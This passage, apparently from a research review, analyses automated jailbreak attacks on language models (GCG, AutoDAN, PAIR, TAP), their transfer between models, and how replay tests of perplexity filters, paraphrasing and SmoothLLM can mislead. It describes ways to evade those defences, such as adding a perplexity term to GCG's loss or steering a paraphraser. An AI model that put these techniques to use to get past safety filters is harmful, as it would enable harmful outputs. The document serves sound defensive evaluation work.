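*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR from separate conversations to a branching tree. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of every prompt still in play. An evaluator, another language model, removes those that no longer ask for the same thing as the goal. TAP sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search. Otherwise, TAP keeps the highest-scoring prompts and their conversation histories for the next round.

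In their TAP experiments, Mehrotra and colleagues used four variations per prompt, kept at most ten prompts per round and allowed ten rounds, which limits the search to $4\times10\times10=400$ queries. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation per prompt and no pruning.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP's two additions, branching and the removal of off-topic prompts, separately on GPT-4 Turbo. The full attack succeeded on 84% of goals with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times for each goal. Without removing off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% and needed an average of 55.4 queries. The removal step improves success as well as saving queries because TAP keeps only ten prompts per round, and off-topic prompts can push out useful ones.

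TAP's stopping rule depends on the evaluator being right. Mehrotra and colleagues found that GPT-4, as the evaluator, accepted 13% of the replies that people judged to be failures, so a saved TAP prompt may never have worked.

### Budgets and early results

Query counts for GCG measure something different from those for PAIR and TAP, though papers often compare GCG's 256,000 with a few dozen for the other two. For GCG, a query is one evaluation of a candidate's loss on a local copy of the model. For PAIR and TAP, it is a full reply from the target model, 150 tokens long in these experiments, and the count excludes calls to the attacker and the judge. The averages also differ, because the 10.0 queries Chao, Robey and colleagues report for PAIR on Vicuna cover only the goals on which it succeeded.

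PAIR is still much faster than GCG. Chao, Robey and colleagues measured 34 seconds per goal for PAIR on Vicuna and 1.8 hours for GCG, which also needed a graphics processor with enough memory for the model. AutoDAN's running time is close to GCG's. Liu and colleagues measured about 12 minutes per prompt for AutoDAN and 15 for GCG, which they let stop early when a reply contained no refusal phrase.

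Mehrotra and colleagues compared three of the attacks on 50 goals from AdvBench, a test set built by Zou and colleagues. They took the GCG figures from the PAIR paper instead of running GCG themselves.

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 98% | 4% | 90% |
| PAIR | 94% | 0% | 60% |
| GCG | 98% | 54% | Not possible without the weights |

All these models are now several generations old, and the table matters mainly because later tests of defences often started with the same attacks and models. The attacks' results differed most clearly on Llama 2, which refused nearly everything the attacker models wrote. GCG, which had access to Llama 2's gradients, succeeded on half the goals.

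Even these baseline figures depend on the set-up. In their main results, Chao, Robey and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on 56% of JailbreakBench's 100 goals against Vicuna and 2% against Llama 2, with the classifier Llama Guard as the judge. Liu and colleagues reported 45% against Llama 2, but they removed its system prompt and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. An experimenter who starts with GCG's successful prompts for Llama 2 may therefore have 27 out of 50 to replay, or two out of 100.

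### What an experimenter can carry over

The usual artefact to reuse is the finished prompt, which all four attacks produce for each goal they solve. Evaluators can also reuse a universal GCG suffix on goals outside the original search.

AutoDAN's search makes each prompt for a single goal, but some of the prompts also work on other goals. Liu and colleagues took the prompt for one goal and tried it on the next twenty. On Vicuna 7B, the reused prompts succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 31% for single-goal GCG suffixes and 34% for the original handwritten prompt. On Llama 2, the rates were 28%, 13% and 2%.

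An experimenter can re-run AutoDAN on a defended system, starting the search from its handwritten prompt or from a population saved from an earlier run. The experimenter can also reuse the instructions for PAIR's or TAP's attacker model in a new search. These instructions describe the goal and the methods of persuasion but nothing specific to one target, so they need no changes for a defended system.

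Sometimes a team keeps only the algorithm and its settings. In an early study of defences, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) ran GCG with its default settings on different models. They also kept the original scoring rule, which counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Re-running the search takes the most computing time, but the resulting suffixes at least fit the model under test.

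| Attack | What the searches leave behind | What these researchers reused |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Single-goal suffixes, universal suffixes, settings | Zou and colleagues sent universal suffixes to commercial models. Chao, Robey and colleagues and Mehrotra and colleagues sent suffixes found on Vicuna to other models. Jain and colleagues reused the settings. |
| AutoDAN | Readable prompts, a starting population | Liu and colleagues sent finished prompts to other models and tried them on other goals. Each new search began from the same handwritten prompt. |
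| PAIR | Readable prompts, attacker instructions | Chao, Robey and colleagues replayed finished prompts on other models and against two defences. Mehrotra and colleagues ran the attack again on each target. |
| TAP | Readable prompts, attacker and evaluator instructions | Mehrotra and colleagues replayed finished prompts on other models, but ran the whole attack again on models protected by Llama Guard. |

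Replay is most attractive for GCG because it replaces hours of computing with one response per goal. It saves much less for PAIR and TAP, whose searches often end after a dozen queries and take at most 90 and 400 respectively.

### Transfer between models

An attack transfers when a prompt found on one model also works on another. Researchers first measured this to see whether attacks could be developed on open models and then used against commercial ones. The same measurements indicate which artefacts are likely to still work when the target changes, including when a defence is added.

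Zou and colleagues optimised universal suffixes on Vicuna, and in one case also on Guanaco, another open model. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new goals. The better of the two Vicuna-only suffixes succeeded on 34% of goals against GPT-3.5 and 35% against GPT-4. Counting a goal as reached if any of four suffixes worked raised these rates to 87% and 47%, but the rate for Claude 2 stayed at 2%. They suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

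Chao, Robey and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG. They took prompts that had worked on one model and measured what percentage also worked on each of the others.

| Model receiving the prompts | PAIR prompts found on GPT-4 | PAIR prompts found on Vicuna | GCG prompts found on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | – | 27% | 4% |
| Gemini | 44% | 25% | 4% |
| Vicuna | 71% | – | – |
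| Llama 2 | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude 1 | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GCG did better than PAIR only on GPT-3.5, and that lead depends on the denominator. On Vicuna, GCG had solved 56 of the 100 goals and PAIR had solved 88. If the GPT-3.5 percentages cover only the prompts that worked on Vicuna, about 32 goals carried over with GCG and about 46 with PAIR, which puts PAIR ahead as a share of all 100 goals.

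Mehrotra and colleagues ran a similar test with TAP. The table shows how many successful prompts they got from each source model and how many of those worked on other models.

| Attack and source model | Prompts | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | PaLM 2 | Gemini Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, GPT-4 Turbo | 42 | 33 | 20 | 24 | – | 34 | 10 | 31 | 6 |
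| TAP, GPT-4 | 45 | 29 | 25 | – | 29 | 31 | 12 | 28 | 5 |
| TAP, Vicuna | 49 | – | 11 | 7 | 16 | 20 | 12 | 27 | 4 |
| PAIR, GPT-4 Turbo | 22 | 15 | 12 | 18 | – | 18 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 30 | 23 | 19 | – | 19 | 19 | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 47 | – | 8 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 16 | 2 |
| GCG, Vicuna | 50 | – | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

None of the prompts worked on Llama 2. Across the seven other models, prompts found on Vicuna succeeded in 28% of trials for TAP, 19% for PAIR and 4% for GCG. These rates are somewhat inflated, because Mehrotra and colleagues ran the GPT-4 judge ten times on each prompt and counted a success if any verdict was positive.

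The transfer rates in this table also depend on which prompts are counted. Of PAIR's 22 prompts from GPT-4 Turbo, 18 worked on GPT-4, a higher share than TAP's 24 of 42. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that PAIR may solve only goals that are easy on any model. TAP's larger collection includes harder goals, which lower its transfer rate even though it reaches more goals in total.

GCG succeeded against GPT-3.5 57% of the time in tests by Chao, Robey and colleagues, but 8% of the time in tests by Mehrotra and colleagues. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had been updating its models against suffixes like GCG's. Steady hardening does not explain the difference, though, because they tested a version from June 2023 and Chao, Robey and colleagues tested a later one, from November. The two studies also used different judges and goals, and neither isolates the cause.

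### Why readable prompts carry over better

GCG chooses each token for its effect on one model's loss, given the other tokens. Another model may split the same text into different tokens or respond differently to an odd combination of them. A readable prompt relies on role-play, an appeal to authority or some other framing that many models have learned to respond to. Chao, Robey and colleagues explain PAIR's transfer similarly, saying that its prompts exploit weaknesses that language models share because their developers train them on similar data.

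Liu and colleagues say GCG overfits to the source model. When they tested prompts found on Llama 2 against Vicuna 7B, AutoDAN's succeeded on 73% of goals and GCG's on 14%. Part of AutoDAN's advantage came from its handwritten starting prompt, which alone reached 34% on Vicuna. The search added the rest, even though it ran on Llama 2.

Results from Zou and colleagues support the idea of overfitting. During one run, they periodically tested the current suffix on commercial models. Its success rate rose in the first half of the search and then declined, while the loss on the source models kept falling slightly. The final suffix from a GCG run may therefore transfer less well than one saved halfway, even if it looks better on the model it was optimised against.

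How well a GCG suffix transfers to another model also depends on what it was optimised for. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues measured a 7% success rate for suffixes optimised on Vicuna for one goal each. Zou and colleagues reached 34% on the same version with a single universal suffix, optimised for 25 goals on two sizes of Vicuna. The studies used different goals and scoring rules, but the higher rate for the universal suffix fits the explanation that a suffix that must work in many situations cannot rely as heavily on the peculiarities of one.

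Readable prompts don't always transfer to other models. AutoDAN prompts developed on Llama 2 succeeded on less than 1% of goals against GPT-4, and prompts developed on Vicuna almost never worked on Llama 2, whichever attack produced them. None of these studies varied readability alone, so it is unclear how much of the difference in transfer comes from readable text and how much from the starting material or the length of the search.

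### Unequal losses under replay

A defended system often contains the same model on which the attack found its prompts, so replaying them against it can be easier than transferring them to another company's model. How much easier depends on the defence. Further training changes the weights, which makes the target partly a different model, so the transfer results are most relevant there. An input change such as SmoothLLM leaves the weights alone but breaks up the exact sequence of tokens that a GCG suffix needs. An ordinary sentence usually keeps its meaning when a few characters are altered. When Chao, Robey and colleagues replayed prompts for Vicuna against SmoothLLM, GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 5% and PAIR's from 88% to 39%, relative drops of 91% and 56%.

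Replay also removes different things from each attack. PAIR and TAP can no longer use the target's responses to find wording that a filter allows. AutoDAN can no longer generate new variants, and its saved prompts all derive from one handwritten text. Chao, Robey and colleagues note that well-known handwritten jailbreaks are distinctive enough for a carefully designed filter to catch. Such a filter might stop most of an AutoDAN collection while letting PAIR's more varied prompts through.

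The amount that replay adds to the shortfall $s_D$ varies with the attack and the defence, so no fixed correction can remove it. PAIR's smaller proportional loss against SmoothLLM shows only that its old prompts kept more of their effect. A new GCG search on the defended system might still do as well as a new PAIR search.

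## Replaying old attacks against the first defences, 2023

Zou and colleagues released GCG in July 2023. By early October, researchers had tested perplexity filters, paraphrasing and SmoothLLM against it, and each defence seemed to remove most or all of the attack success that GCG's suffixes added. The main evidence came from replay tests, though the same researchers also tried attacks adapted to their defences, with mixed results.

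### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines it for a sequence of tokens $W=(w_1,\dots,w_n)$ as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(W)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Pr(w_i\mid w_{<i})\Big).$$

The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so every plain harmful request in that set passes and only text added by an attack can trigger a rejection. Because averaging perplexity over a long ordinary request can hide a short odd string, they also tried a windowed filter, which checks ten tokens at a time and rejects the prompt if any window is too improbable.

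Their suffixes came from a GCG search run jointly on Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B, with no filter present. Without a defence, the suffixes succeeded on 79% of goals on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. Both filters blocked every suffix on all five models tested, except for a 1% pass rate for the plain filter on ChatGLM.

For the adapted attack, Jain and colleagues added a perplexity term to GCG's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}.$$

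A larger $\alpha$ makes the search favour fluent text over the harmful opening. At $\alpha=0.1$, nearly all the new suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At higher values, the suffixes were fluent enough but no longer jailbroke the model. Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter works even against an attacker who knows about it, with the optimisers available at the time. They found this surprising because an optimiser for images would easily satisfy both terms.

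However, shortening the adapted attack's suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised its average ASR from 32% to 52%, and raised the share of suffixes that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Neither figure is the ASR on the filtered system, where a suffix has to both pass the filter and jailbreak the model. If both rates cover the same suffixes, the share of 10-token suffixes that did both could be anything from 0% to 32%. Some of the successes counted in the ASR are also not due to the suffix, because the models answer some harmful requests without any attack.

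*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, dates the finding to late 2023 and calls for adaptive attacks to test such defences. It also describes perplexity filters as appealing because they rarely block legitimate users, but the filters did less well in tests by Jain and colleagues. On ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the plain filter blocked an average of 6% and the windowed filter 9%. For Vicuna the figures were 11% and 15%. Jain and colleagues call blocking one legitimate query in ten untenable, and suggest passing suspicious prompts to another defence instead of rejecting them.

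### Paraphrasing

In the paraphrasing defence, a second language model rewords the prompt before the target model receives it. A good paraphrase keeps the sense of an ordinary request but is unlikely to reproduce a meaningless string exactly. Jain and colleagues replayed their GCG suffixes with ChatGPT as the paraphraser. They also measured how often each model answered the harmful requests without an attack.

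| Target model | GCG suffix, no defence | GCG suffix, paraphrased | Plain request, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed 63 of the 65 percentage points that the suffix had added to the attack success rate on Guanaco. A third of the attacks still succeeded, but Guanaco answers 31% of the plain requests even without a suffix (last column). On Alpaca the suffix added only one point, so that row hardly tests the defence. Alpaca's rate after paraphrasing fell below its plain-request rate because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, and the target model received the refusal instead. Part of the protection therefore comes from ChatGPT's own safety training.

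These results cover only GCG's suffixes. A paraphraser can drop a meaningless string, but it is meant to preserve the meaning of a readable prompt, and AutoDAN and PAIR prompts depend on their meaning to work.

An attacker who knows about the paraphraser can try to make it output a working jailbreak. Jain and colleagues describe an attacker who first finds a prompt that works on the target model, then uses GCG to find an input that makes the paraphraser return that prompt. With an open model as the paraphraser, they found an input that made it return all ten tokens of an adversarial string. This shows that the method can work, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often it succeeds. The search also required the paraphraser's weights, which an attacker would not have for ChatGPT.

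Paraphrasing reduced the models' scores on AlpacaEval by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspect that the loss would be greater for prompts that contain worked examples.

### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM relies on the same fragility but changes characters instead of rewording the prompt. It handles each prompt in four steps:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. It randomly changes $q$% of the characters in each copy. It can replace scattered characters (a swap), replace a continuous block (a patch) or insert new ones.
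3. It runs the model on every copy, and a judge labels each response as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half the responses are jailbreaks, it returns one of those at random. Otherwise, it returns one of the others.

A tie therefore counts in the defence's favour. SmoothLLM can change any part of the prompt, because it has no information about whether there is a suffix or where it starts.

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) first ran GCG on the undefended models, where its suffixes succeeded on 98% of goals for Vicuna 13B and 51% for Llama 2 7B Chat. They then sent the same suffixes through SmoothLLM. When it swapped characters in more than six copies of each prompt, the ASR fell below 1% on both models. With two copies and 10% of the characters swapped, the ASR was 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

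Two choices in the set-up affect these figures. SmoothLLM used the same judge internally that scored the test, and for GCG that judge counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a jailbreak. When SmoothLLM changed 20% of the characters, the model sometimes answered that the text made no sense. Counting those answers as jailbreaks makes the defence look worse than it is.

The other choice favours the defence. For their main comparison, Robey and colleagues tried six values of $N$ and five of $q$ on the evaluation prompts, then reported the best combination's result on those same prompts. This matters little for GCG, whose success rate was below 1% at many settings, but it could matter more for attacks that SmoothLLM only weakens.

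SmoothLLM needs $N$ model responses for each user request, and altering the characters also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. On PIQA, a test of common-sense reasoning, Llama 2's best accuracy with $q=5$% and 20 copies was 70.3%, down from 76.7% without the defence. Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

### What the certificate guarantees

Robey and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee, which they call a certificate. It depends on an assumption about the attacker's suffix. Let $G$ be the goal and $S$ a suffix that jailbreaks the model. The suffix is $k$-unstable if, for any altered version $S'$ of the same length,

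$$S' \text{ fails to jailbreak}\iff d_H(S,S')\ge k,$$

where $d_H$ is the number of positions at which the two strings differ. Changing $k$ or more characters always breaks the attack, and changing fewer never does. Robey and colleagues describe this as a simplification. They support it with measurements of GCG suffixes, whose success rate fell by at least half at nearly every level of random change.

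Let $\alpha$ now be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defence holds unless more than half the copies jailbreak the model. If $j$ is the number that do, then

$$\Pr(\text{defence holds})=1-\sum_{j>N/2}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}.$$

With ten copies, the defence holds with probability 0.99985 when $\alpha=0.9$, 0.62 when $\alpha=0.5$, and 0.15 when $\alpha=0.3$. When $\alpha$ is below one half, the vote helps the attacker. For example, at $\alpha=0.3$ a prompt survives random changes 70% of the time but gets past SmoothLLM 85% of the time.

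The value of $\alpha$ follows from $k$. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ belong to the suffix, and SmoothLLM swaps $M$ of them for random characters from an alphabet of $v$. Then

$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}}\sum_{\ell=k}^{i}\binom{i}{\ell}\Big(\frac{v-1}{v}\Big)^{\ell}\Big(\frac{1}{v}\Big)^{i-\ell}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $i$ of the $M$ swaps land in the suffix. The inner sum allows for a random character that happens to match the one it replaces. (The paper prints $\binom{M}{i}$ where the count of ways to choose $i$ suffix characters is $\binom{m_S}{i}$, apparently a slip.)

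The average GCG prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. With $q=5$%, SmoothLLM swaps eight characters in each copy of the prompt. For ten copies and a 100-character alphabet, the formulas give the following results:

| Changes needed to break the suffix ($k$) | Probability that one copy fails ($\alpha$) | Probability that the defence holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | Over 0.9999 |
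| 5 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.01 | Under 0.0001 |

SmoothLLM uses the same settings in every row, and only the suffix differs. Raising $q$ would help against sturdier suffixes but would also damage ordinary prompts more.

In image research, a "certificate" is a stronger guarantee than SmoothLLM's. Randomised smoothing, the method that inspired SmoothLLM, runs an image classifier on many noisy copies of a picture and can guarantee that the prediction stays the same under every change up to a certain size. SmoothLLM's certificate covers only suffixes with a known $k$, and the attacker chooses the suffix. GCG's suffixes were fragile at least partly because its loss doesn't reward suffixes that still work after some characters are changed. The guarantee depends on the fragility of the suffixes tested, so an attacker who searched for sturdier ones could find some that it doesn't cover.

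### An adapted attack that was no stronger

Robey and colleagues searched for suffixes suited to SmoothLLM. GCG needs a gradient, and SmoothLLM doesn't have one because it draws randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. They first tried to minimise GCG's average loss over many such copies, much as EOT averages over the random changes in an image defence. This failed because altering a character can change how the text splits into tokens, so the copies had different numbers of tokens and their gradients did not line up.

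They therefore built a surrogate, a substitute system that GCG could attack. It replaces random tokens in the suffix instead of random characters in the prompt, which keeps every copy the same length. The attack minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}L\big([\mathrm{Tok}(G);Z_j],\,T\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Tok}(G)$ is the goal in tokens, $Z_1,\dots,Z_N$ are randomly altered copies of the suffix, $T$ is the harmful opening that GCG aims for and $L$ is GCG's loss. Robey and colleagues sent the resulting suffixes to the real SmoothLLM with ten copies. They did no better than suffixes made for the undefended model.

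One interpretation is that SmoothLLM is robust, because GCG did not find suffixes that still worked after random changes, even with an objective that rewarded such suffixes.

The other possibility is that the surrogate attack was weak. Replacing a token usually changes several characters at once, so a suffix tuned to survive token replacements may not survive scattered single-character changes. The surrogate also leaves the goal intact, while SmoothLLM alters both the suffix and the goal. And the search has to lower the loss on many copies of the prompt at once, which may take more steps than GCG needs for one prompt.

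The attack's success rate on the surrogate helps separate these explanations. If the suffixes fail there, the optimiser has not solved even the surrogate problem. If they succeed there but fail on SmoothLLM, the surrogate is a poor substitute for the defence, which is one of the faults that Pintor and colleagues list for image attacks. Neither result would show that SmoothLLM is robust. An attacker could also stop using gradients and score each candidate by how many of its altered copies jailbreak the model.

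An adapted attack can easily be worse than the original. Jain and colleagues tested retokenisation, a defence that randomly splits a prompt's tokens into smaller pieces. For their adapted attack, they limited the suffix to single characters separated by spaces. This attack succeeded on 11% of goals on Vicuna, no more than the plain requests did, while the original GCG suffixes succeeded on 52% against the same defence. Without the replay, the adapted attack's weakness would have been harder to see. SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of replayed GCG suffixes to almost zero, so replaying them could not show whether the surrogate attack was also weak.

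### Readable prompts against the same defences

The teams that developed AutoDAN and PAIR also ran replay tests, to show that their prompts survived defences that stopped GCG. For AutoDAN, Liu and colleagues used a perplexity filter with a threshold taken from AdvBench. For PAIR, Chao, Robey and colleagues took the threshold from JailbreakBench's goals and stated that their evaluation was static.

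| Test on Vicuna | Attack | ASR without filter | ASR with perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | GCG | 79% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | GCG | 97% | 39% |
| Liu and colleagues | AutoDAN | 98% | 98% |
| Chao, Robey and colleagues | GCG | 56% | 3% |
| Chao, Robey and colleagues | PAIR | 88% | 81% |

Perplexity filtering did not make AutoDAN's prompts less effective. Liu and colleagues report that its prompts against Vicuna had an average perplexity of 46, measured with the small language model GPT-2, compared with 1,532 for GCG's. *ArtPrompt* (2024), which introduced a jailbreak that uses pictures made of text characters, also used GPT-2 and the AdvBench rule. Its threshold was 175.57, well above AutoDAN's average and far below GCG's.

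The three GCG results are harder to reconcile. All three teams set the perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request, but 39% of GCG's attacks succeeded in one test and almost none did in the other two. The tests used different goals, judges and GCG settings, so "GCG against a perplexity filter" doesn't describe a test precisely enough to repeat it.

Chao, Robey and colleagues conclude that PAIR is significantly harder to defend against than GCG, but replaying finished prompts cannot establish this. Some of the percentages are also based on very few prompts. For example, PAIR's 100% relative drop against SmoothLLM on Llama 2 means that it went from succeeding on four goals to succeeding on none.

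Attacks that use readable prompts can also show differences between defences that GCG does not. Robey and colleagues compared the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM on JailbreakBench's goals, averaging over four models. GCG's ASR was 0.5% with the filter and 0.75% with SmoothLLM, so the two defences look equally good against GCG. PAIR's ASR was 53% with no defence, 36% with the filter and 21% with SmoothLLM.

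### Why saved prompts do worse the second time

A replay test can show a drop in success even if the defence does nothing. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time. An experimenter who saves only the prompts that worked keeps some that succeeded by chance.

Suppose an attack produces 100 prompts, of which half always succeed and half succeed on 50% of samples. The experimenter tries each prompt once and saves the ones that work, which on average are all 50 reliable prompts and 25 of the unreliable ones. When these 75 are replayed on the same model with no defence, the 50 reliable prompts succeed again, but on average only 12.5 of the other 25 do, for a success rate of 83%. Every saved prompt had worked during the search, so the success rate appears to fall by 17 points.

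In general, let $p$ be a prompt's probability of success on one sample, which varies from prompt to prompt. The average success rate of the saved prompts on a fresh sample is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]},\qquad\text{so the apparent loss is}\qquad 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

In the example, $\mathbb{E}[p^2]=0.625$ and $\mathbb{E}[p]=0.75$. The loss is zero only if every prompt either always works or never does.

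The effect comes from discarding the failures. If the experimenter replayed all 100 prompts, about 12.5 of the 25 that had failed would now succeed, and the total would return to 75.

A search that stops at its first success makes the effect stronger, because over many attempts even weak prompts are likely to produce a success by chance. Suppose every prompt that an attacker model writes for a goal has a 5% chance of success. With 90 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.95^{90}$, or 99%. The search would succeed on nearly every goal, but its saved prompts would then succeed only 5% of the time. PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN stop when they detect a success. Basic GCG doesn't check for success, so it is less likely to save a suffix because of one chance result.

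The effect also depends on how the target model generates text. Chao, Robey and colleagues set the target's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most probable token each time. The same prompt should then get the same reply, so an attack that succeeded originally should succeed again when replayed without a defence. Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the effect when a defence alters the prompt, because even a small edit can change the reply. A prompt that only just worked may therefore fail after any edit.

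### Replaying prompts without the defence

To correct for the apparent loss, the experimenter sends the saved prompts to the undefended model again and uses the success rate of the fresh responses as the baseline. In the example above, the baseline for the 75 prompts would be 83%. If 60% of them succeeded against a defence, the drop to report would be 23 percentage points instead of 40.

Some of those 23 points may still not be due to the defence. A prompt fitted closely to one model can fail on any slightly different version of it, as GCG's poor transfer suggests. A second control tests for this by replaying the prompts on a model with a change that should not make it safer. If the defence is further training, the change could be an equal amount of training on ordinary text. If the defence is a system prompt, the change could be a neutral prompt of the same length.

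Write $r_0$ for the success rate of the saved prompts during the search, $r_1$ for their rate on the undefended model with fresh samples, $r_2$ for the rate on the harmlessly changed model and $r_D$ for the rate on the defended one. The apparent loss then splits into three parts:

$$r_0-r_D=\underbrace{(r_0-r_1)}_{\text{lucky prompts}}+\underbrace{(r_1-r_2)}_{\text{any change}}+\underbrace{(r_2-r_D)}_{\text{this defence}}.$$

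If the harmlessly changed model gave 70%, then 17 of the 40 points in the example would come from lucky prompts, 13 from the effect of any change and 10 from the defence itself. A deployer who worries only about copied prompts still benefits from the 13 points, but could have gained them from a routine model update. Even the 10 points from the defence apply only to old prompts.

Setting $q$ to zero is a useful control for SmoothLLM because it keeps the copies and the vote but changes no characters. If the model samples at random, the vote alone stops some attacks. A prompt that succeeds on half its samples will succeed on at least six of ten copies only 38% of the time. In the example with 75 saved prompts, about 59, or 79%, would get past the vote with no characters changed.

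In tests by Chao, Robey and colleagues, a perplexity filter hardly affected the success rate of PAIR's prompts on Vicuna but cut it from 51% to 17% on GPT-3.5, although the same attacker model wrote the prompts for both. The prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 may have been more unusual text, or GPT-3.5 may have refused some of them when they were replayed. The reported rates for the undefended models come from the original search, so they cannot settle the question. A control that replayed the same prompts without the filter would help.

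Besides SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter, Robey and colleagues tested a simple defence that deletes words not found in a dictionary. This is close to a control for similar PAIR prompts, because PAIR writes in ordinary words and the deletion should change little. PAIR's success rates were identical with and without this defence on all four models. On GPT-3.5 the rate was 76%, which the perplexity filter cut to 15%. If Robey and colleagues drew new responses for this test, luck explains little of the filter's effect, but if they reused the saved responses wherever the defence deleted nothing, the identical rates aren't evidence either way.

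## Shared benchmarks and their rules for defended models, 2024

By early 2024, papers that tested the same attack on the same model often reported very different success rates. Mazeika and colleagues compared ten papers on automated attacks and found nine ways of measuring success. Two public benchmarks from that year standardise different parts of the test. HarmBench has a fixed list of attacks, which researchers run on every model. JailbreakBench has fixed goals, a fixed judge and ready-made defences, and researchers can test any attack.

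### HarmBench: one list of attacks

HarmBench's 510 goals consist of 200 ordinary requests, 100 requests with supporting context, 100 requests for copyrighted text and 110 requests that refer to an image. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models. Each attack produces prompts, the model answers them at temperature 0, and a classifier judges the answers.

The list includes both re-run and replayed attacks. GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP start a new search on each model that gives the attacker enough access. A transfer version of GCG reuses suffixes optimised on four Llama 2 and Vicuna models, and a transfer version of TAP reuses prompts found on GPT-4. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the closed helper models in some attacks with the open model Mixtral, which they acknowledge can weaken those attacks.

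Mazeika and colleagues limit every response to 512 tokens so that the measured ASR can stabilise. Earlier papers used various lengths, and the choice alone could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases. A model may start by agreeing and refuse a few sentences later, so a response cut off early can be counted as a success.

They also set aside 100 goals for development and 410 for testing, and forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test goals. Attacks that need a judge during their search must not use the one that scores the test, so the benchmark includes a second judge for the search. But the second judge repeated 26 of the 41 errors that the scoring judge made on a hand-labelled set of responses. An attack that learns to exploit the second judge could therefore still have some failures counted as successes.

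Mazeika and colleagues left filters and input changes out of their comparison. They argue that testing such a defence properly requires an attack designed for it, and that without one it is hard to tell a robust defence from a poorly tested one. They considered a fixed list of attacks adequate for defences trained into the model. Their results give some reason for caution about this, since every model did badly against at least one attack, and a model that resisted the whole list could still fail against an attack outside it.

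### JailbreakBench: fixed defences, any attack

In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues instead standardised the defences but not the attacks, because they expected a good attack to differ from one defence to the next. The benchmark pairs its 100 harmful goals with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. It specifies its models' system prompts, a temperature of 0, responses of 150 tokens and a Llama 3 judge, which Chao and colleagues chose from six candidates.

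Researchers may submit any type of attack with any settings, but the attack must not change the system prompt, write the start of the model's reply or use the benchmark's judge. The rules for defences are less strict. A team submits its code, and Chao and colleagues flag any defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless goals. Llama 2 refuses over 60% of them with no defence, so this rule catches only extreme cases. The submission rules do not require teams to attack their own defences.

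### Reading an entry for a defended model

For each goal, a JailbreakBench artefact contains the prompt, the model's response, the judge's verdict, and the number of queries and tokens used. It also records the attack's settings and overall success rate. Anyone can therefore judge a response again or send the same prompt to another system.

All the results Chao and colleagues report for defended models come from replay tests, so none of the attacks searched against a defended model. GCG had found its prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Vicuna, so those prompts were transferred from another model even without a defence.

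On a sample leaderboard page in the paper, the row for GCG against Llama 2 with a perplexity filter lists the threat model as "white-box access", meaning access to the weights. GCG had that access when it searched on the undefended model, but it never searched against the filtered one. A reader could mistake the row for a white-box attack on the whole system.

The query counts have the same problem. The attack that combines a handwritten template with random search is listed at 25 queries for Llama 2 both with and without the filter, because there was no new search. That figure also omits the queries used to develop the template and the suffix from which the search starts.

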